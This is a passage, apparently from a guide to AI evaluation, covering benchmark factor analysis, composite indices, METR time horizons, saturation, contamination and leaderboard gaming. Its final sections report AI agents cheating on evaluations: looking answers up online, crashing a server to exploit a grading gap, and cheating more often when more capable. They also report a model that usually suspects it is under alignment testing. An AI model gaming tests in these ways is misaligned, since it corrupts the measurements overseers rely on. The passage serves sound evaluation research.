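Researchers have since extended the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the benchmarks into one number, to four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores better than a single ability did. However, the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, for example that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. They also included human test-takers, who find some puzzles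 easy that models find hard and some science questions hard that models find easy, so one ranking could not fit both people and models. An evaluator who is comparing models only with each other may therefore need fewer than four abilities.

### What the general factor could be

Epoch AI describes two explanations for a dominant general factor. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that improving it makes them better at everything. Or they may have many unrelated abilities that each need their own work, and developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way.

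Differences in scale explain part of the pattern. When Kearns removed the effect of parameter count, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since it does not reflect how much text a model was trained on. A general ability could also be real even if it is linked to size, since larger models may do better because they have more of it.

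Shared training probably explains some of the rest. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few original models, so they inherit the same strengths and weaknesses. Training can also improve one ability while weakening another. Models with a particular kind of instruction training did much better on the factor specific to instruction-following, but tended to do worse on the factor specific to a test of reasoning about stories. These results come from comparing existing models, not from experiments, and the worse performance on the story factor was less consistent.

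Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence that models have many separate abilities, and considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence. A better test would give models an unusual task outside their training data and check whether general ability predicts the results. This is hard to arrange because outsiders rarely know what the training data contain.

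Under either explanation, a high general score is a sensible basis for shortlisting models for ordinary work. It is much weaker evidence of how well a model will do a task that developers have had no reason to train for, such as applying one agency's benefit rules in a minority language.

### Small factors and safety

The share of variance a factor explains depends on how much models differ on it, not on how much the difference matters. Models A and B are almost equal in accuracy, but B scores clearly better under the caseworkers' penalty, largely because it abstains more often. Even if abstention explained only 5% of the variance across the agencies' 40 models, it would still determine which of these two the office should choose.

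About half of the safety benchmarks examined in the 2024 study *Safetywashing* correlated highly with general capabilities, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks by building a more capable model. The other half need separate attention, and they do not all measure the same thing. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks using 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%.

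| Factor | Benchmarks | How they are graded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Other trained scoring programs |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. But the three groups also match three kinds of grader, so some of the separation may come from the grading and not from the models. Do-Not-Answer, for instance, is meant to test refusal of harmful requests, yet it grouped with TruthfulQA. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their names for the factors only summarise the patterns, and that the data do not clearly show whether there are two factors or three. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) similarly reports that one dimension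 is too few for HarmBench alone, but its analysis does not show what the others are.

The conflict within refusal strictness is clearer. OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores correlated at about −0.7 with those on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 75% and answers 80%. Both average 77.5%, although they would behave very differently in use. If the evaluator averages three similar tests of refusal with one test of harmless requests, the stricter model leads 86% to 76%. The two extra tests add little information but triple the weight of refusal relative to answering harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

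None of these methods can detect a failing that every model shares. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to remove questions on which all the models got the same result, because such questions contain no information about differences between models. A failing that only one model has is almost as hard to find this way. If only one of the agencies' 40 models ever disclosed a claimant's address, the data protection test would have little effect on a factor analysis, but it would be the most important result for anyone about to buy that model.

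## Putting results on a common scale

The benefits office has scores for Models A and B on four dimensions, but its director will want to know which model is better overall. Answering with one number requires a composite index, which combines the scores from several tests. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average. Epoch AI estimates a single capability from whichever benchmarks a model has results for. METR converts performance on a set of tasks into a length of human working time.

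### How weights decide a ranking

| | Correctness | Abstention | Consistency | Languages | Average, equal weights | Average, abstention counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 25 | 85 | 90 | 70 | 61 |
| Model B | 78 | 68 | 70 | 60 | 69 | 69 |

The abstention score is 100 minus the model's hallucination rate on the 500 questions (75% for A and 32% for B).

A wins by one point with equal weights, but B wins by eight with double weight on abstention. Equal weights give abstention 25% of the total, and the two models tie when it makes up 26.7%. Few people could justify choosing 25% over 27%, so the office should not choose a model based on A's one-point lead.

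Equal weights also involve a value judgment, because they count a point of correctness the same as a point of abstention. They give the most influence to the dimension on which the models differ most. A's 2-point lead in correctness is worth only half a point in the average, while B's 43-point lead in abstention is worth nearly 11.

The type of average matters too. An ordinary average lets A's 90 on languages make up for its 25 on abstention. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises a very low score more heavily. The geometric mean puts B ahead by 69 to 63, even with equal weights.

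The office keeps data protection out of the average and makes it a pass-or-fail condition because it does not accept any disclosures. Suppose A disclosed a claimant's details in 2 of 100 staged attacks and B in none, and staff added scores of 98 and 100 as a fifth dimension. A would still lead, by 75.6 to 75.2. A larger weight would increase the penalty for a disclosure, but higher scores on other dimensions could still offset it.

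For the other dimensions, staff should agree on weights with caseworkers before anyone sees the totals. They should also publish the four scores and the range of weights over which the winner stays the same.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25%.

| Category | Evaluation | What models do | Questions or tasks | Weight |
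|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete office projects and produce files | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out tasks in business software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer from a long document | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do computer tasks by typing commands | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Do scientific tasks by typing commands | 70 | 15% |
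| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions or abstain | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The index weights its categories equally, but not its individual questions. One CritPt question is worth a quarter of an index point, as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond, so the index is sensitive to the choice of a few questions. For a model that solves half the tasks in CritPt and Terminal-Bench-Science, the choice of tasks in those two evaluations could give the index a standard error of up to 1.2 points. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

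The AA-Briefcase score is an Elo rating calculated from pairwise comparisons between models, on the 400-point scale that leaderboards use for votes. It measures how well a model does relative to the others in the comparison, whereas most of the other scores are shares of tasks completed.

AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations (1 minus the hallucination rate). LFM3-1.7B, the very small model with a hallucination rate of 8%, earns 4.6 of the 5 points for avoiding hallucinations, while Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on accuracy, earns only about 2. A model that never answered would earn all 5. Because the weight is low, this doesn't distort the index much, but a buyer who cares greatly about invented facts will also learn little about them from the total.

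How useful the index is depends on what the buyer needs. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that it has limitations and may not suit every use, but is confident that it is more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. The index is mostly text-based and in English, and the company reports multilingual performance separately. The benefits office could use the index to draw up a shortlist, but it covers almost nothing about letters in minority languages. Because Artificial Analysis publishes the weights, a buyer who has the individual scores can recalculate the total with different weights.

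### Diversity and stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt compare a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others average each model's rank on each task. Averaging ranks avoids comparing a point on one test with a point on another, but it makes the result depend on which other models are included.

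The office can see this by ranking its own two models. A comes first on three dimensions and second on abstention, for an average rank of 1.25, and B's average is 1.75. Suppose the office adds three small models that are worse than both A and B at everything except abstention, where they rank between B and A. A then drops to fifth on abstention and its average becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.75. B now has the better average rank, although neither A nor B has changed and nobody would consider buying the other three.

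Zhang and Hardt measured how sensitive 18 benchmarks were to irrelevant changes of this kind. The more the tasks in a benchmark differed in how they ranked the models, the more easily such a change could alter the overall ranking. If all the tasks rank the models the same way, the overall ranking is stable, but any one of them would have produced it. Adding varied tests to an index makes it cover more of what people care about, but makes the ranking depend more on how the evaluator combines the scores.

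### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A weighted average works only if every model has a score on every benchmark, but newer models often lack scores on old benchmarks, and older models lack scores on new ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles these gaps. The index uses the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark also has a slope, which corresponds to a question's discrimination. The estimates use only the scores, without assumptions about release dates, developers or computing power. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on some of the benchmarks used for each.

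Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change how well the formula fits the data, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by convention. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. These two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Anchors of 0 and 20 would fit the data equally well, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

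WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

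A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. A simple average would count the ARC-AGI gain as more than twice as large, while the ECI counts both as evidence of the same 10-point improvement. ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it is little use further away. For a model with an ECI of 120, the formula predicts a score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI and 12% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML would leave much room to distinguish that model from a weaker one.

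Scores near 0% or 100% contain little information about capability. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to a common range, are between 10% and 90%. It also estimates each benchmark's noise separately and reports a 90% interval for each model.

The ECI has no explicit weights, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. If Epoch AI added several hard programming tests, models that are unusually good at programming would probably rise on the index. Another drawback is that an ECI of 150 has no meaning outside the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks. METR's scale has units that are easy to understand, but it needs tasks that people have been timed on.

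### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. The version it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task would take a person between a second and about 30 hours.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them largely the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4, the task counts as 2 hours, rather than the arithmetic mean of 2.5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid timings or none,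 so it used an expert's estimate.

Each agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or failure. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating and make sure that the agent had enough tokens. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

- p is the model's chance of completing a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
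- h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 0 and p is 50%.
- b is the slope, which is how much the log-odds of success (the left-hand side) fall each time the task doubles in length.

At a success rate of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. If b is 0.7, the model reaches that rate on tasks that are 1.39 / 0.7, or about two, doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. A model with an 8-hour horizon at 50% therefore has a horizon of about 2 hours at 80%.

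| Human time | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

A steeper curve, with a slope of 1.4, would put the 80% horizon at 4 hours. So two models with the same headline figure can differ in how much work someone could safely give them.

METR (2026) warns that its data cannot support an estimate of the 99% horizon, which would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each range of lengths. Extending the curve with a slope of 0.7 puts that horizon at about 5 minutes, but even a few faulty tasks would ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model would appear to have a horizon of zero.

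The name also causes confusion. A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent does not necessarily have an even chance on each 2-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

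### The results of November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. METR's original long-run trend was one doubling every six to seven months, or a three- to fourfold increase a year.

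METR needed harder tasks because the old set had become unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Adding long tasks takes a lot of human work, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, but this is harder when nobody can quickly check whether the work is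 good. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks does not mean a model can do 27 hours of work that depends on judgement.

### How much the horizon depends on modelling choices

METR examined its own method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). It had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to about 20%, and it looked for other modelling choices that could affect the results as much. Its main example was Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours.

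| Source of uncertainty | Possible effect on recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | 50% horizon up to 35% shorter, 80% horizon up to twice as long |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Little change in most 50% horizons, but 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | 50% horizon perhaps 30% shorter, 80% horizon perhaps 20% longer, both very uncertain |

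In one test of the curve, a better performance produced a worse score. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because a single slope has to fit all the tasks. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

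The curve that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it had the same slope for every model. If that is right, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and differences between models in that fraction are mostly noise. Most reasonable alternatives gave figures inside METR's published error bars, but those are very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

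### Criticisms and replies

Several critics object that the estimates rest on too few tasks. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out in December 2025 that only 14 tasks took between 1 and 4 hours, the range that contained the horizons of that year's best models. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could improve its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The post also notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of 1 to 2 hours but had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, because its failure on every task of 2 to 4 hours pulled the whole curve down. METR has since added tasks. It accepts that individual horizons are imprecise and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

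The human times are another weak point. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR estimated in March that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects more broadly that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample.

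These errors affect the trend much less than they affect any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged.

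An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the trend would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. METR has a similar worry about its longest tasks. Most of their times are estimates, and a consistent error in those estimates could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025.

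Jonas Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons could be wrong by a factor of ten. A statistician who works with METR agreed with his way of calculating them, and METR describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought. Because a single curve produces both the 50% and 80% horizons, getting better at long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. An agent's measured success rate on tasks of the relevant length is therefore a better guide to its reliability than METR's curve.

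The most practical objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas an employee draws on past conversations and knowledge of the organisation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

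Naam did not compare METR's own measurements with the companies' figures. The longer horizons come from converting ECI scores into time horizons, which adds an assumption, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than how tidy they are. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to ignore. METR had already found gaps of this size between kinds of work, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. METR also compares its 2-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or contractor, not by someone who knows the project. Naam's figures are good evidence against using METR's horizon to predict how much of a company's research an agent can do alone, but not evidence that the horizon is wrong for METR's tasks.

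Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart are equally hard. They re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a curve that could bend, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both tenfold increases look the same on the chart. Their method also predicted held-out results better than the best of METR's methods on all twelve measures, although many of the differences were small.

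The correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their more important warning is that nobody knows whether longer tasks will get harder for AI at the same rate as they get longer for people. There could be another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, and a model that crossed it quickly would seem to have made a huge advance.

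### Do any of these scales have equal units?

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, takes this doubt much further. He argued in August 2026 that no available scale of AI capability has equal units. The Celsius scale does have them, since one degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. A ranking is enough to claim that one model is better than another, but claiming that AI progress is speeding up, or that one new model was a bigger advance than another, requires a scale with equal units.

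Time horizons may not measure capability in equal units, as two neighbouring versions of Claude illustrate. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes in METR's revised figures, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, this single update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it is a step of 1.3, which looks much more ordinary. The number of doublings also rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, at about one doubling for every 6 percentage points. The same results can therefore look like explosive growth or steady improvement, depending on the scale.

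Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may come from how long people take to solve problems, not from AI. The time a person needs tends to grow exponentially as problems get harder. A schoolchild might answer a multiplication question in seconds but need years of study to answer one from a doctoral exam. If AI steadily became able to solve harder problems, its progress would then appear exponential when measured in human time. METR itself points out that doubling the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate does not double the work it can take over. This weakens the argument that twice the time is worth twice as much because employers pay for time.

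The units of the ECI depend on the logistic curve that Epoch AI chose. On this curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of log-odds, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves might fit about as well and space the models differently. Nguyen and Fithian's correction to the time horizon has the same limitation, since they also measure difficulty with a logistic curve.

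The choice of benchmarks may be a bigger problem than the curve. Designers write new benchmarks to separate current models. If these separate models more sharply than older benchmarks did, steady progress can look like acceleration. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and the ECI began to rise faster in the same year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures but not on WeirdML. It suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on set-ups like WeirdML's, and that there may be too little early data to detect a change. Lewis's explanation also fits, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and new ones cannot change its slope, but the data do not show which explanation is right.

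The dispute affects how to read METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's models had been gaining ECI points about twice as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much the conclusion depends on the ECI. The doubling is meaningful as a statement about the index, but it shows that capability grew twice as fast only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much capability as a point lower down, and nobody has shown that it does.

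Many useful comparisons do not need equal units:

- Rankings survive, within their error bars, because stretching or squeezing a scale does not change the order of the models on it.
- Some comparisons of progress survive. The advance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 must be larger than the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because it includes it. Comparing two advances that do not overlap is much less secure.
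- Claims in a scale's own units survive. The length of checkable software task that models complete half the time can double every 3.6 months whether or not capability does.
- Measures of something that people already care about, such as money, security incidents or jobs, do not need converting into capability at all. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad guide to AI progress as a whole.

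The benefits office's penalty score belongs with these last measures. Its unit is one correct reply, and the caseworkers decided that a wrong reply cancels out three correct ones. B's lead of 57 to 35 is therefore equivalent to 22 correct replies per 100 questions. B's lead of 69 to 61 in the weighted average can't be interpreted this way, because nobody has worked out how many points of consistency a point of language coverage is worth.

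## How a metric stops measuring what it was built for

Model B's lead of 57 to 35 is useful only while the benefits office's 500 questions still test whether a model gives correct advice. Over time, metrics tend to stop measuring what they were built to measure, because models improve, answers leak and developers learn what earns a high score.

### Saturation

When Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, came out in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, introduced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 74.2% with tools. The exam was too hard to distinguish many of the models available at its release, and it may soon fail to distinguish the best ones as their scores approach the maximum.

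In item response theory, the information a question provides about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of getting it right. This is largest when P is 50% and falls towards zero as P approaches 0% or 100%. The table shows how this affects sample size. Every row assumes that the stronger model's odds of a right answer are 1.65 times the weaker model's (a gap of half a unit of ability when a is 1), that all the questions are equally hard, and that the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference without pairing the results.

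| Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 1,100 |
| 50% | 62% | 250 |
| 80% | 87% | 460 |
| 95% | 97% | 1,700 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 8,200 |

A designer can delay saturation by including questions that range widely in difficulty. The test then stays useful for longer, but it has fewer questions near any one model's level, so each result is less precise.

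The usual sign of saturation is that several leading models score near the maximum and their error bars overlap. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, where current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about 13 errors in 10,000 images.

When a test saturates, evaluators can no longer use it to put an upper limit on a model's ability, which they need to show that the model cannot do something dangerous. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the interval extended to 60 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish any upper limit from them.

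The obvious remedy is to write harder items, but this takes a lot of work (timing humans on 50 new 32-hour tasks would require over 3,200 hours), and the items might be too easy for models by the time they were ready. An evaluator can also use other evidence. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. This saves time, but it makes the assessment depend on the company whose model is being tested.

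Evaluators need not throw a saturated benchmark away. It can still screen small models or show that an update has broken something.

### Contamination

Even if a benchmark is absent from a model's training data, an agent with internet access can find the answers during the test. NIST cites work by Scale AI, which found models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, reduced performance by about 15%.

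The best sign of contamination is a lower score on fresh items that are no harder than the old ones, especially if some models' scores fall much more than others'. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for GSM8K. The comparison requires new items and people to confirm that they are as difficult as the old ones.

The benefits office accidentally made a rough version of the comparison. On its first 200 questions, A scored 85% and B scored 80%, but on the 300 that staff added later, both scored 77%. A may have lost its lead because it had seen some of the earlier letters. But the 5-point loss has a 95% interval from about −2 to +12 (assuming that the models' results differ on 14% of questions in both sets), so it could easily be chance. The office has also never published the letters, so staff keep all 500 questions.

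Keeping questions private prevents many leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faulty items or judging whether the questions support the claim. Testing a model also makes the questions less private, because the evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's computers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers who serve their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. An evaluator can ask a developer not to keep the questions and can regularly replace some of them, but replacing all of them at once would prevent comparison with earlier results.

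### Faulty items

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, that hardly changes how to interpret a score of 50%, but it could account for every apparent mistake by a model that scores 95%. Vendrow and colleagues estimate that about 5% of GSM8K items are faulty, and an audit of τ-bench found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks.

A suspiciously high score can also indicate faults. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. A model that scores 99% has probably learned some of the key's wrong answers, which suggests contamination.

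Evaluators can find likely faults in an answer key with little effort by looking for questions where strong models agree with each other but not with the key, or where stronger models do worse than weaker ones. An expert then decides which answer is right. The expert should also check a random sample of the answers marked right, because an audit of only those marked wrong will miss the faults that raise scores. After correcting the key, the evaluator has to rescore all the old replies, because results under two different keys are not comparable.

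The office's reference answers can also go out of date. If the government raises a payment and staff forget to update the answers, a model that correctly follows the new guidance loses 3 points.

### Competing for a leaderboard

A measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Singh and colleagues looked for this effect in records of 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons covering 243 models. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants in private and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

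Choosing the highest of several scores favours luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping error bars, that any developer may test variants if there is capacity, and that new votes soon remove the effect of luck. It estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

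A rough calculation supports that estimate. With 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good models will on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Singh and colleagues reported larger gains from simulations, but their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena points out that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ.

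Private testing also teaches a developer what voters like, and new votes do not remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but the variant that voters prefer may be no better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed items and uses an LLM judge, so the result may not carry over to the site itself. This is a fair objection to the numbers, but a large gain on one test with little improvement elsewhere is still a good sign that the model has learned that particular test.

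Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Developers would lose some useful private feedback. LMArena promised a milder change. If more than 10 models are tested privately in parallel, it will label the published score "provisional" until the released model has another 2,000 votes. The extra votes correct for luck but not for tuning a model to please voters.

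### Passing a test without doing the task

Sometimes the agent itself gets a high score in a way the evaluator did not intend. In a December 2025 write-up, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this "evaluation cheating". Under its definition, a solution counts as cheating if it undermines the measurement, even if the agent broke no stated rule or did not understand what the evaluator wanted.

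CAISI searched its old test logs and found two kinds of cheating. In one, the agent obtained a solution it was not supposed to have, for example by looking it up online. In the other, it exploited a gap in the automatic grading, for example by crashing a server when the task was to exploit a particular weakness in it. At least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, contained a success from exploiting a grading gap. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, at least 0.3% of logs contained a success from looking up answers. Even a few per cent can change which model scores higher in a close comparison, and the error favours models that cheat.

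An evaluator can check for cheating by including tasks that have no honest solution, because a model can pass them only by exploiting a loophole. NIST describes an experiment of this kind by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, in which some leading models cheated in most cases and more capable models generally cheated more.

Reading the logs also reveals cheating, but reading them by hand can take too long, and NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare cases. CAISI therefore has three language models score each log and combines their scores, so it also has to validate these LLM judges. Closing the loophole is more reliable but can make a task less realistic. If an evaluator cuts off the internet, the agent cannot look up the answer, but it also cannot read the documentation a programmer would normally use.

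### Models that recognise a test

Tests of propensity are harder to interpret now that models often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. But with a figure this high, there is very little evidence of how the model behaves when the thought does not occur to it. At the same percentage, only 20 of 500 runs would provide such evidence. If the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in that situation could still be as high as 16%.

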